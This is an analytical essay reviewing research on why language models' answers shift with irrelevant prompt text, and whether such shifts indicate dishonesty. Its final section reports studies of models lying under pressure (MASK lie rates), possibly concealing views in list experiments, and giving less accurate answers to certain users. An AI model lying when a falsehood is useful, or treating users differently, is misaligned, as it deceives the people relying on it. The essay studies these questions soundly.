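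The study also tested for a pattern like the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues had reported, comparing users whose descriptions suggested a basic reading level with users who seemed to read at an advanced level. Averaged over the five tests, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was 3.3 points lower for the basic readers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.7 points lower. Both models were less accurate for the basic readers on every test. The newer model's gap was far smaller than Claude 3 Opus's 26 points.

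Other descriptions of the user lowered accuracy more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the user seemed to believe everything, and to 16.0% when the user demanded proof. Oddly, these opposite traits had almost the same effect. The descriptions may not be irrelevant, though. One user "requires primary source documentation" before accepting any claim, so a careful assistant without documents might reasonably decline to answer.

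Descriptions that fitted the question sometimes raised accuracy. On the biomedical test, they raised it from 46.8% to 49.3% on average. But the researchers had the models write these descriptions from the questions, so some contain clues to the answer. For the question of where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, one described a student of "chronobiology research in German universities". This description fails the evidence test because it points towards a German university.

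The biographies in these experiments are artificial, but models now routinely receive similar text. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all store details about users and add them to later conversations. The paper reports that stored profiles can make a model more likely to give false answers that suit the user. However, a profile may also contain the user's opinions about the question, which don't count as irrelevant details.

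### Non-clinical details in medical questions

In medicine it is harder to say which details are irrelevant. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered non-clinical information in realistic patient cases and found that models took it into account when making decisions about care. They also examined whether the changes affected men and women differently. Gourabathina told MIT News that models often train on medical exam questions but then do quite different work, such as judging how severe a case is.

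A patient's gender is relevant to a question about abdominal pain, but it would be irrelevant to a question about the normal range of blood sodium if that range were the same for everyone. Even spelling mistakes could matter, because sudden trouble with writing can be a symptom. A change in the recommended care is therefore an error only if the altered detail should have made no difference for that patient.

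*Robust or Suggestible?* asked two models to predict harmful drug reactions for patients who differed in education, insurance, housing and religion, and treated all of these details as clinically irrelevant. But housing can carry some information about how likely a bad reaction is, because people without stable housing may differ in diet, other illnesses or access to care. The clearest test would fix those factors in the prompt and vary only the housing.

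Researchers can also compare a model's changes with those of doctors. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gives models and clinicians the same cases with changes in gender, writing style and format. If clinicians also change their decisions, the detail may be relevant after all, or they may share the model's bias. A response effect is more likely if only the model changes. These decisions involve judgment about risk, so a changed recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the model got a medical fact wrong.

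### One word before a false claim

Developers often put labels such as "Reference:" or "Example:" before text that they add to a prompt. In June 2026, Zhu, Li and Liu tested whether the label affects how models use the text (*Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*). They added a false claim to each of 500 MMLU-Pro questions, such as "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that wrong option. They changed only the label and counted how often the model gave the wrong answer in the claim. The table shows these rates and accuracy without a claim.

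| Model | Accuracy without the claim (%) | "Instruction:" (%) | No label (%) | "Example:" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 95.6 | 72.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 74.8 | 44.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4 | 85.4 | 73.4 | 32.0 |

On 421 of the 500 questions, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer after the label "Instruction:" but not after "Example:", and the reverse never happened. The label had little effect when the model had to work out the answer itself. GPT-5.5 never adopted the false answer on arithmetic problems with a misleading earlier solution.

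The label changes what the sentence means, so this 84-point gap is not purely a response effect. A competent reader could reasonably take "Instruction: The answer is (B)" to mean that the user wants B as the reply, and "Example: The answer is (B)" to mean that B only illustrates the format. The model's reply after "Instruction:" is a false answer to the question, but it may be what the user asked for.

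Two other comparisons come closer to testing an irrelevant change. The labels "Reference:" and "Evidence:" mean much the same thing before a bare claim, but GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 80.2% of the time after "Reference:" and 71.6% of the time after "Evidence:". The researchers also tried an invented word, "Zorple:", which gives no information about the claim. Llama-3-8B adopted the false answer 88.4% of the time after "Zorple:", 15 percentage points more than with no label and slightly more than after "Instruction:".

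## Why do answers move when nothing relevant has changed?

No one can fully explain why answers move, in people or in models. Survey researchers have four main accounts of why people's answers move, and each implies different predictions about which questions should be fragile. In experiments on models, researchers have found several ways that irrelevant text can affect an answer. The human account that best fits the model data is that people answer from a sample of whatever comes to mind. But the similarity is mostly in the results, because nobody has found the same process inside a model.

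### Four accounts of the survey respondent

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps in answering a question. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, turn them into a judgement, and pick a response. An earlier question can affect any of these steps. Tourangeau and Rasinski later developed the idea in a book with Lance Rips, and Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller tasks inside each step, such as filling in missing details of a memory. On this account, the text around a question should matter most when the question is ambiguous, because people can use that text to decide what the question means. There is little direct evidence that people go through the steps in sequence, so the list is most useful as a guide to where an answer can go wrong.

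Jon Krosnick argues that doing all four steps well takes effort, and that people who lack the ability or motivation may settle for an answer that is good enough, which he calls satisficing. They may take the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the statement says, or choose "don't know". Response effects should therefore be larger for hard questions, for less able people and towards the end of a long interview. The Gallup experiments on option order described earlier fit this fairly well.

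The political scientist John Zaller doubts that most people have a ready-made opinion to report. They hold many considerations, some on each side, and answer from those that come to mind. Suppose someone has seven considerations for a new road and three against, and answers from whichever one comes to mind. That person will support the road 70% of the time. An earlier question about traffic noise could bring the objections to mind more often and lower the figure to 50%. A person whose considerations all favour the road will support it either way. So people with mixed considerations should change their answers most, in a direction that depends on what the context brings to mind.

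The fourth account treats the survey as a conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people assume a speaker's remarks are meant to be relevant. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this to questionnaires, where respondents take the wording, the options and the earlier questions as hints about what the researcher wants to know. Schaeffer and Presser (2003) similarly describe how people bring norms from everyday life into the interview. On this account, added text should matter when a respondent can take it as a contribution to the conversation. A respondent could take "This is something we ask everyone in the survey" that way, but not "grfogdm".

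### Copying words from the prompt

The simplest effect in models is contextual entrainment, in which a word that appears in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, whatever the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* gives the example of putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, which makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and appearing in the prompt can multiply it by 10 to 100.

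The researchers traced part of this effect to attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for a small set of heads whose removal would reduce entrainment the most, and found 36 out of 1,024 for questions about capital cities. They then set the output of those heads to zero and tried new questions. A sentence about another country's capital had raised the wrong city from about 1,757th place among all possible tokens to 38th. With the heads off, the city ranked about 1,290th, and the model's other abilities hardly suffered. This is evidence that the heads help cause the effect, because it shrank when the researchers turned them off. Other kinds of fact depended on different sets, containing between 3% and 11% of the heads.

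But the right capital always kept the highest score. Adding the sentence cut its average lead over the wrong city from 10.8 to 7.7, which still makes the right answer about 2,000 times as probable as the wrong one. Entrainment can change an answer only if the copied word already scored nearly as high as the top answer.

Entrainment doesn't simply disappear as models get larger. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different kinds of text raised the score of a wrong word in seven Cerebras-GPT models. The table gives an example of each kind of text and the average rise it caused.

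| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| "Calculator." | 0.82 | 1.97 |

A rise of 0.82 multiplies a word's odds against an unaffected word by about 2.3, and a rise of 1.97 multiplies them by about 7. The larger models were therefore much better at resisting false statements and worse at ignoring random words. Kukreja and colleagues describe the trend with a power law, where N is the number of parameters:

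rise in score = a × Nᵇ

The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words, with the same signs in a second family of models. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned, and that only copying applies to random words. This is plausible, but the researchers measured only outputs and didn't look for the two processes inside the models. All the models are also small and old by current standards.

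Entrainment doesn't explain why letter strings change answers. If GPT-5.4 had copied from the strings in the Champions League example, it would have answered "grfogdm", not "Napoli". Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that copying can't be the whole cause, because their letter strings share almost nothing with the questions or the answers.

### Borrowing a property from an unrelated sentence

Irrelevant text can also lead a model to a wrong answer that the text never mentions. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" before "The original language of A Secret was", and Llama-3 8B continued with "Japanese" instead of "French". They call this class-based misgeneralisation. The model combines the kind of answer the question calls for (a language) with a property of Honda (its country) and produces the language of Japan. When the sentence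 before a similar question was about an Italian opera composer, the answer became "Italian".

The experiment paired each of about 27,600 factual prompts with up to 3,900 unrelated sentences. Llama-3's answer changed in 38.3% of cases, although its accuracy fell by only about 4 points. The researchers then checked 500 candidate answers that had entered a model's top three only after the unrelated sentence was added. Of these, 71% were the right kind of answer and also reflected a recognisable property of the sentence. That figure depends on what the annotators counted as a connection, so the tests inside the model matter more.

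A model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped at a given layer. In one Llama-3 example, the leading word was "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and "Japanese" only at the last step. This sequence fits the explanation but doesn't establish cause. To test that, Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which the unrelated sentence had determined the answer. They then blocked the model from attending to that sentence at two layers, and in 465 cases the answer flipped to one based on the question.

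On average, the probability of the borrowed answer fell by 12.4 points, from 25.5% to 13.1%. The same interference at two random layers lowered it by 4.5 points, so about a third of the drop may come from disturbing any two layers, but the chosen layers clearly matter more than others.

These were base models. In ordinary writing, neighbouring sentences are usually related, so a Japanese film is somewhat more likely to come up after a mention of Honda. Borrowing from a nearby sentence may therefore help a model predict text but cause errors when it has to answer a question.

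### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

A model can also learn to associate a topic with the grammar of the sentences that usually express it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built this association into 21,606 training examples by giving each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. They trained OLMo-2 models on these examples, then asked for the same facts using another topic's sequence.

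Changing the grammar reduced the accuracy of the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, from 94% to 40%. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the expected answer 93% of the time. The change in grammar therefore affected the model's answers far more than the change in meaning. Since the researchers created the association themselves, the experiment shows that training can teach a model this shortcut.

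Their most striking example is less typical. A model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answered "France", but when they filled the familiar patterns with random words like these, the largest model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time.

The evidence on commercial models is weaker. When GPT-4o classified messages as positive or negative, with some words replaced by synonyms, its accuracy was 69% on "familiar" sentence patterns and 36% on "unfamiliar" ones. The researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some of this gap would appear even without a grammatical shortcut. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether its training included the relevant data. Sentence patterns could explain why a paraphrase changes an answer, but they don't explain well why letter strings placed before an unchanged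 question would change it.

### Stopping sooner

Some models reason less when a problem comes with irrelevant text. *Reasoning Shift* tested this by putting long extracts from Shakespeare before maths problems. With the extracts, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12% shorter up to its first candidate answer and 36% shorter after that, when the model was checking the answer.

The model's checking might be shorter only because its earlier reasoning differed. To rule this out, the researchers cut off the end of the reasoning, as in their test of stated confidence, but then had the model write 64 new tokens. They changed only the amount of Shakespeare before the problem.

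| Irrelevant text | Reasoning ended within 64 tokens (%) | New text contained "wait" (%) | New text contained "but" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 | 46 |
| 128 tokens | 26 | 10 | 38 |
| 16,000 tokens | 46 | 5 | 20 |

The irrelevant text therefore makes the model stop sooner, but the researchers found no sign of confusion when they read its reasoning. Occasionally the reasoning included a remark that the passage was irrelevant, then went straight on to the problem.

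Less checking is probably only part of the reason for the extra errors, because the Shakespeare passage also made checking less effective. On olympiad maths problems, Gemma 4 31B got 72.7% right without the passage and 67.0% with it. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning, the 67.0% rose to 68.3% if they left the passage in the prompt and to 71.8% if they removed it.

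Further training of a small Olmo model suggests the same. It lengthened the model's reasoning after a long irrelevant conversation from 1,611 tokens to 2,606, nearly back to normal. But accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, compared with the 96.1% the retrained model scored without irrelevant text.

Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum for their main results, so shortened reasoning can't explain them. The letter strings also don't shorten every model's reasoning. With reasoning effort set to high, they shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 20%, hardly affected GPT-5.5's and lengthened GPT-5.4's by 10%.

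### What the attribution graphs show

Shimgekar and colleagues, who added one word to each question, also used attribution graphs to study three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B). These graphs approximate a model's computation as a network of features and estimate how much each feature contributes to the answer. A feature might respond to insults or to the word "banana".

Shimgekar and colleagues measured how much each feature's activity varied between versions of the same question. They called the steadiest quarter of features core nodes and the most variable quarter variant nodes. On the school science questions, adding a word reduced the average activity of core nodes by 32% to 42%. The activity of variant nodes rose by 108% after a polite word, 155% after a random word and 163% after profanity. They suggest that the added word diverts computation away from stable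 reasoning.

The graphs don't establish this. The researchers defined variant nodes as those whose activity changed most, so a large change in them is expected. Many may simply detect the new word, since the most active features included ones for "please", "banana" and various insults. A model has to represent a word to process it, even if the word doesn't affect its answer. The percentages also look more dramatic than the standardised effects, which were all about 0.1 or smaller.

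The internal changes also don't track the errors closely. Profanity increased the influence of variant nodes more than random words did (70% against 55%), but random words lowered accuracy more. Of the three models, only Gemma-2-2B had clearly lost accuracy in the main experiment, which did not include Qwen3-1.7B. A causal test would be to switch off the variant nodes and check whether the right answers came back, but Shimgekar and colleagues leave this to future work.

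### Where instability arises in training

Zhang and colleagues followed one seven-billion-parameter model from the Olmo 3 family through training from start to finish, using copies that its developers saved at many points and released. They measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, along with its instability (INS) and its losses on the worst-hit questions (WTD).

Instability grew gradually during pretraining, when the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It jumped at the start of midtraining, which uses a smaller selection of data, then settled at a lower level while accuracy kept improving. Instability rose substantially again during supervised finetuning, in which the model learns from example answers, while accuracy changed only modestly. Preference optimisation, which trains the model towards the better of two answers, then raised both accuracy and instability.

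Two other families show a similar difference between base models and the assistants made from them:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, assistant | 73.8 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, assistant | 78.5 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

INS could have risen without irrelevant text gaining more influence, because turning a base model into an assistant often makes its answer probabilities more extreme. Suppose a question has two options, and irrelevant text lowers a base model's probability of the right answer from 0.55 to 0.45. If later training made every difference between scores five times as large, the same text would lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. The preferred answer flips in both cases, but the measured change grows from 10 points to 46. Gemma's assistant also started with more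 right answers, so irrelevant text could turn more of them wrong.

The choice of training data may matter too. Zhang and colleagues compared Olmo copies that shared pretraining but had different midtraining data. The copy trained on question-and-answer material had an accuracy of 44.9% and an INS of 6.5, and the one trained on maths and code had 43.1% and 5.2. The starting copy had an INS of 5.0, but its accuracy was 25.4%, close to chance on four options, so irrelevant text was mostly shifting its guesses. They describe these comparisons as observational. With only one copy per mixture, the differences could have other causes.

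### Testing the human accounts on models

As described earlier, GPT-5.4's uncertainty about a bare question modestly predicted the size of the change but not its direction, and judged ambiguity predicted neither. Zhang and colleagues calculated uncertainty for each of 1,690 questions:

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of right answers without irrelevant text. Uncertainty is highest when the model is right half the time.

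The link between a model's uncertainty about the bare question and the size of the change in its answers is real, though modest. When Zhang and colleagues used the same answers to measure both, the correlation was 0.66 on a log-odds scale, but an unlucky run of answers would distort both measurements. When they used separate answers for each, the correlation was 0.21. Noise in the remaining answers would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43.

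The ambiguity result counts against interpretation, the first of the four steps, as the main source of trouble. If irrelevant text worked by changing how the model reads a question, answers to unclear questions should have changed more than answers to clear ones. The test is imperfect because the three judges were models and unanimously flagged only 5% of the questions as unclear. But the errors also fit this conclusion, since only 6% of GPT-5.4's new mistakes on MMLU-Pro came from answering a different problem from the one in the question. The false facts on SimpleQA look like failures of retrieval, and the arithmetic slips on MMLU-Pro look like failures of judgement. The four steps are a convenient way to sort such errors, but a false fact doesn't show that the model has a separate retrieval step that failed.

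Satisficing describes the shortened reasoning well. The model settles on its first acceptable answer, reasons less after earlier problems in a conversation, and loses accuracy mainly on medium and hard problems. But the causes must be different, because a model doesn't get bored or tired. Satisficing also predicts that more able respondents will give more stable answers, whereas in Olmo's preference training, accuracy and instability rose together.

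Conversational inference best explains cases where the added text looks as if it is meant to help. An unrelated passage changed far more of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers when the prompt called it "possibly related to the image", and on-topic sentences harmed arithmetic performance more than off-topic ones. Training on conversations might strengthen this tendency, since it rewards a model for using what the user writes, but no one has shown that this caused the rise after finetuning. Conversational inference doesn't explain the letter strings, and it fits poorly with the Shakespeare experiment, where the model could identify the passage as irrelevant and still check its work less.

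Zaller's account best fits the predictors of when answers move. An answer that draws on mixed considerations should be easier to move, and answers to uncertain questions did move more. Meaningless text favours no particular consideration, so it should move answers in unpredictable directions, and it did. Text with content should move the answer towards that content, as when mentioning Honda led to the answer "Japanese".

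Much the same results would appear if irrelevant text just nudged the scores of all the possible answers at random, as it may, because a nudge changes the outcome only when two scores are close. If a nudge lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1, a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.27, but a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.997. Zhang and colleagues argue that this difference in how far probabilities can move doesn't fully explain why uncertain questions shift more, since the correlation was also 0.21 for changes in log-odds. But a fall from 0.999 to 0.997 would rarely show up in 20 answers, whichever scale is used. Their simulation applied the same small shift to every question, so it doesn't rule out larger random shifts.

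Models therefore resemble Zaller's respondents in how their answers vary, but not necessarily in why. A person who wavers about a new road can usually name reasons on both sides, while a model that answers Liverpool half the time may only have similar scores for two answers. Cheng and colleagues traced Honda's influence through particular layers, but Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to explain how letter strings change particular answers.

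## Is a changed answer a sign of dishonesty?

A changed answer isn't enough to show dishonesty. If random letters turn "Liverpool" into "Napoli", the model has become less truthful, because its statement is now false. Whether it has become less honest depends on what it internally represents as true at that moment, which the answer alone doesn't reveal. There are at least four possible explanations:

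- The model has no settled belief about who came second, and might give either answer to the bare question.
- It has learned that Liverpool came second, but the letters disrupt its recall or reasoning.
- The letters change its belief for as long as they stay in the prompt.
- It still represents Liverpool as the runner-up but reports Napoli.

Only the last of these is dishonest. To tell them apart, a researcher can repeat the bare question and ask a related one, such as which Group C club dropped into the Europa League. The correct answer is Napoli, so a model that really took Napoli for the runner-up should name another club. The related question has to have the same letters in front and go in a separate request, since a model that can see its earlier answer may stay consistent with it.

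| Explanation | Bare question, repeated | Related question, with the letters | If the audience or incentive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settled belief | Answers vary | Answers vary | No consistent change |
| Failed recall or reasoning | Liverpool | May fit either club | No consistent change |
| Changed belief | Liverpool | Fits Napoli as runner-up | No consistent change |
| False report | Liverpool | Fits Liverpool, if nothing depends on it | Answer may return to Liverpool |

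Failed recall and a false report can look alike, because in both cases the model may still get a related question right. The best way to separate them is to remove any reason to lie, for example by telling the model that only a neutral grader will see its answer. But that instruction also adds text to the prompt, so the comparison needs a control instruction of similar length that doesn't mention the audience.

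### Non-attitudes and insincere answers

Survey researchers face the same problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans' answers to the same policy questions changed from one interview to the next, apparently at random. He concluded that these people had no real opinion and made up an answer when asked. Such answers became known as non-attitudes, and they correspond to the first explanation. The last explanation corresponds to insincere answers, which people may give because the truth is embarrassing or because they want to show support for their side.

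*Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) used several methods to test whether people were sincere when they endorsed the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. The tests ran in four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021.

The simplest method was to ask for honesty. One group read a request to report what they believed to be true, whatever their feelings about the people involved. Another group also read that people sometimes choose answers they don't really believe. On a scale from 0 (Biden would definitely have won anyway) to 1 (definitely fraud), Republicans averaged 0.404 without either message. The first message changed this average by −0.005 and the second by +0.019, and neither change was statistically significant.

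They also ran a list experiment, which lets people endorse a claim without saying so directly. One group saw four statements, such as "I voted in the election", and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group saw the same four plus "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud". The share who agree with the extra statement is then

share = average count with the statement − average count without it

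This method produced an estimate of 52.7% of Republicans, compared with 55.0% when a third group answered the question directly. The 2.3-point difference has a standard error of 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of insincerity.

Bets gave a more precise result. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president on January 21. The same people then chose between two tickets for a $100 prize draw, one that could win only if Trump was president that day and one only if Biden was. The share choosing Trump fell to 20.9%, so about a fifth of those predictions seem to have been insincere. In July 2021, 14.9% of Republicans who weren't offered a bet expected Trump to return to office by the end of August. In a separate group offered a bet with a $500 prize, 14.5% did. A bet on the future gives people a reason to be accurate even if they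 distrust the researcher's view of the facts. But it tests a prediction, and someone could believe the election was fraudulent without expecting Trump to return.

Sincere answers can still be unsettled. About half of the Republicans who endorsed the claim said only that it was "probably" true. When asked again in a second survey, they averaged 0.63 on the same scale, while those who had said "definitely" averaged 0.91. Graham and Yair therefore recommend checking sincerity, confidence and stability separately for each question.

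Repeating the question and using a list also work with language models. Bets work less well, because a model can't use $100 and the offer only adds text to its prompt.

### Eliciting a belief before testing for a lie

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues measures a model's belief separately from what it states under pressure. The pressure comes from a prompt in which a falsehood would be useful, such as a request to draft a misleading press statement. The researchers also ask a neutral question about the same fact three times, in separate requests, and add two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If all the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A second model identifies which version of the fact each reply asserts, and a program checks whether the belief matches the statement made under pressure. A mismatch counts as a lie, but an evasive reply or a missing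 belief doesn't.

Among the models with figures in the paper, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Some later models lie much less. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, lists honesty scores of 72.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on. But the improvement isn't universal. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for its own model.

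Instability can distort these scores in both directions. Scale Labs calculates the honesty score as the share of cases without a lie, and notes that the score rises when a model's beliefs are unclear. A model with no stable beliefs could therefore get a perfect score. Evasive replies and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of cases combined.

Instability can also produce false accusations. Suppose a model answers Liverpool 73% of the time and Napoli 27%, whatever the prompt. The probability that it gives the same answer to three neutral questions is

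0.73³ + 0.27³ = 0.41

so it will often seem to have a belief. The probability that it passes this check and then gives the other answer under pressure is

0.73³ × 0.27 + 0.27³ × 0.73 = 0.12

12% of such cases would count as lies even though the pressure had no effect. The related questions should help identify some of them. A researcher could estimate how many remain by replacing each pressure prompt with one of similar length that gives no reason to lie, a control similar to the noise floor for INS.

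Ren and colleagues checked MASK's labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. That supports MASK as a measure of lying under pressure, but its procedure wouldn't be valid for irrelevant text. The scenarios are written to supply a motive to deceive, so MASK doesn't check in each case whether the model intended to. If the pressure prompts were replaced with random letters, every flip away from a consistent belief would still count as a lie.

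MASK also leaves out prompts that present new evidence, since these could change the model's belief. It repeats questions to deal with unsettled beliefs, but it has no direct test for failed recall. A long, complicated scenario could make a model get a fact wrong by accident, and MASK would record the error as a lie.

### List experiments on models

In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a list experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, and dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (two plus two equals five, and the Earth is flat). A second version added a statement that one of four sensitive things "can sometimes be justified": torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike. Each model reported only how many statements it agreed with, 100 times per version, with the statements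 in random order. As a placebo, Chupilkin added the statement that the Sun rises in the west.

The placebo didn't change the counts. The statement about surveillance raised them for all three models, and the other three statements raised them for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-5. When Chupilkin asked about each sensitive statement directly, Claude said no to all four, while Gemini and GPT-5 said yes only to surveillance. On a scale from 0 to 100, only surveillance scored above 50, and only for Gemini and GPT-5. Chupilkin concludes that Claude and Gemini approve of things that direct questions don't reveal, but warns against treating these approvals as fundamental beliefs.

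The results show that the format affects the answers, but they are weak evidence that the models were hiding anything. A list protects people because the researcher doesn't know which of the ordinary statements each person agrees with. Here, exactly two of the ordinary statements are true, so a count of three shows that the model agreed with the sensitive one. A model hiding its approval would have had as much reason to do so in the list as in the direct question.

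An ordinary response effect could explain the gap for Claude. In Huang's experiment, the same model nearly always said "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" questions with reasoning switched off. Its direct answers to Chupilkin may partly reflect that tendency. A tendency to say "no" can't explain the low scores on the 100-point scale, but a moderate score may also be a reasonable reply to a claim that something can "sometimes" be justified.

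The placebo doesn't settle this either. It shows that a longer list doesn't raise the count when the extra statement is plainly false, but the count might still rise when the statement is harmless and hard to judge, such as a claim about an obscure football result. If such statements also got higher approval in lists than in direct questions, concealment would be unlikely to explain both increases.

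### Does the model still represent the truth?

Another approach is to look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a statement the model has just processed is true. If the probe could still identify the truth while the model stated something false, that might suggest the model had the correct information but misreported it.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether this internal signal persists when the wording changes. They altered true and false statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and machine translation into French and Spanish. On simple, unaltered statements, probes of Llama-3.1-8B nearly always rated a true statement above a false one (AUROC of at least 0.96). The AUROC fell as the wording became less like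 ordinary text, and this happened across four model families.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text with the same kind of alteration, so the probes themselves aren't the main reason for the decline. Facts the models didn't know don't fully explain it either. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in a standard test, the AUROC started higher but fell about as steeply. This makes failed recall a more likely explanation than a false report. If true and false statements become hard to tell apart even inside the model, a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model is hiding the right one.

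But the evidence is indirect. A typing error in a name can remove information the model needs, and a machine translation can change the meaning. The probes also read the model's activity only at the last token of the statement, so they may miss information the model holds. The changes were to the statement itself, so the results may not apply to irrelevant text placed before an unchanged question.

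A probe may not measure belief. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a pattern of activity in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer, the pattern reversed, so a probe reading it would classify false answers as true. The pattern had apparently been tracking which answer was expected in the context, which is usually the true one.

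The researchers refitted the probe to allow for opposite day, then replayed a conversation in which an assistant made mystical claims about chakras and eventually called itself a god. The internal signal reversed for questions about chakras, and Gemma's accuracy on them fell from 77.8% to 0%. For general science questions, the signal hardly changed and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%.

This looks like a changed belief limited to one topic. But in another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the signal switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues think role-playing explains this better than a change in what the model knows. The conversations were few and extreme, but they show that a probe can classify a false statement as true while the model plays a part. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem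 and colleagues (2024) also found that text irrelevant to a statement's truth often changes a probe's output. A lie detector built from such a probe could therefore have its own response effects.

### A misleading gap between reports and probes

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared what models say with what probes detect. They put 100 statements before a true one and asked 21 open models whether the last statement was true, false or neither. In some prompts the 100 statements came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In others they were about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The researchers then calculated a retraction rate:

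retraction rate = true statements accepted only without the added text / all true statements accepted without it

For statements about cities, the median model retracted 27% after the fictional statements and 51% to 53% after the invented ones. The corresponding rates for the probes were below 2%. This difference could mean that the models still knew where the cities were and gave false reports, but it does not establish that.

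That conclusion doesn't follow, because the models weren't given the 100 statements in the probe test. Dies and colleagues relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true in the probe's training data and retrained it. The low rate shows that the retrained probe mostly classified statements about real cities as it had before. It doesn't show how the model represents those cities after it is given statements about Norminsk. A proper comparison would run an unchanged probe on the same prompts that produced the retractions.

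The behavioural result has other explanations. A model that has just read 100 claims about nonexistent places may treat the next claim as part of the same made-up world, which would make "neither true nor false" a fairly sensible answer. The retraction rate counts that answer the same as "false". The models also had to choose a single option at temperature 0, so a small change in probability could produce a retraction.

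### Irrelevant text gives no reason to lie

Without direct evidence of what a model believes, the best guide to whether it is being dishonest is whether it had a reason to misreport. Random letters in a prompt give the model no reason to think the user wants to hear "Napoli". The resulting errors also look accidental, because they affect different questions in different models and include slips such as GPT-5.4's claim that 11 + 9 = 19. Adding letters sometimes even corrects a wrong answer, which would be strange if the model were trying to deceive. These flips are therefore best treated as unreliability.

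Some other additions to a prompt leave the facts unchanged but give the model a possible reason to change its answer. Claude 3 Opus got fewer science questions right when the prompt included a biography of a less educated Iranian user. Part of the drop came from refusals, which aren't lies. But if the model also gave such users wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, it might have been misjudging what they needed or deliberately giving them less. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these two explanations. To help separate them, a researcher could keep the biography and add that an expert colleague of the user will read the answer.

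The distinction between unreliability and dishonesty also arguably matters less than it seems. People want a model to be honest so that they can get the information it has. If incidental details of phrasing determine its answer, they can't rely on it for that information, even if there is no intent to deceive. Someone who asks a question only once can't tell whether a false answer came from unreliability or dishonesty.

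I find this persuasive as a reason to care about flips, but not as a reason to call them lies.

Answers that change with irrelevant changes to the prompt are a good reason to measure stability alongside honesty. But lies should cluster where a falsehood would be useful, while accidental errors needn't, so a user can guard against the two in different ways.

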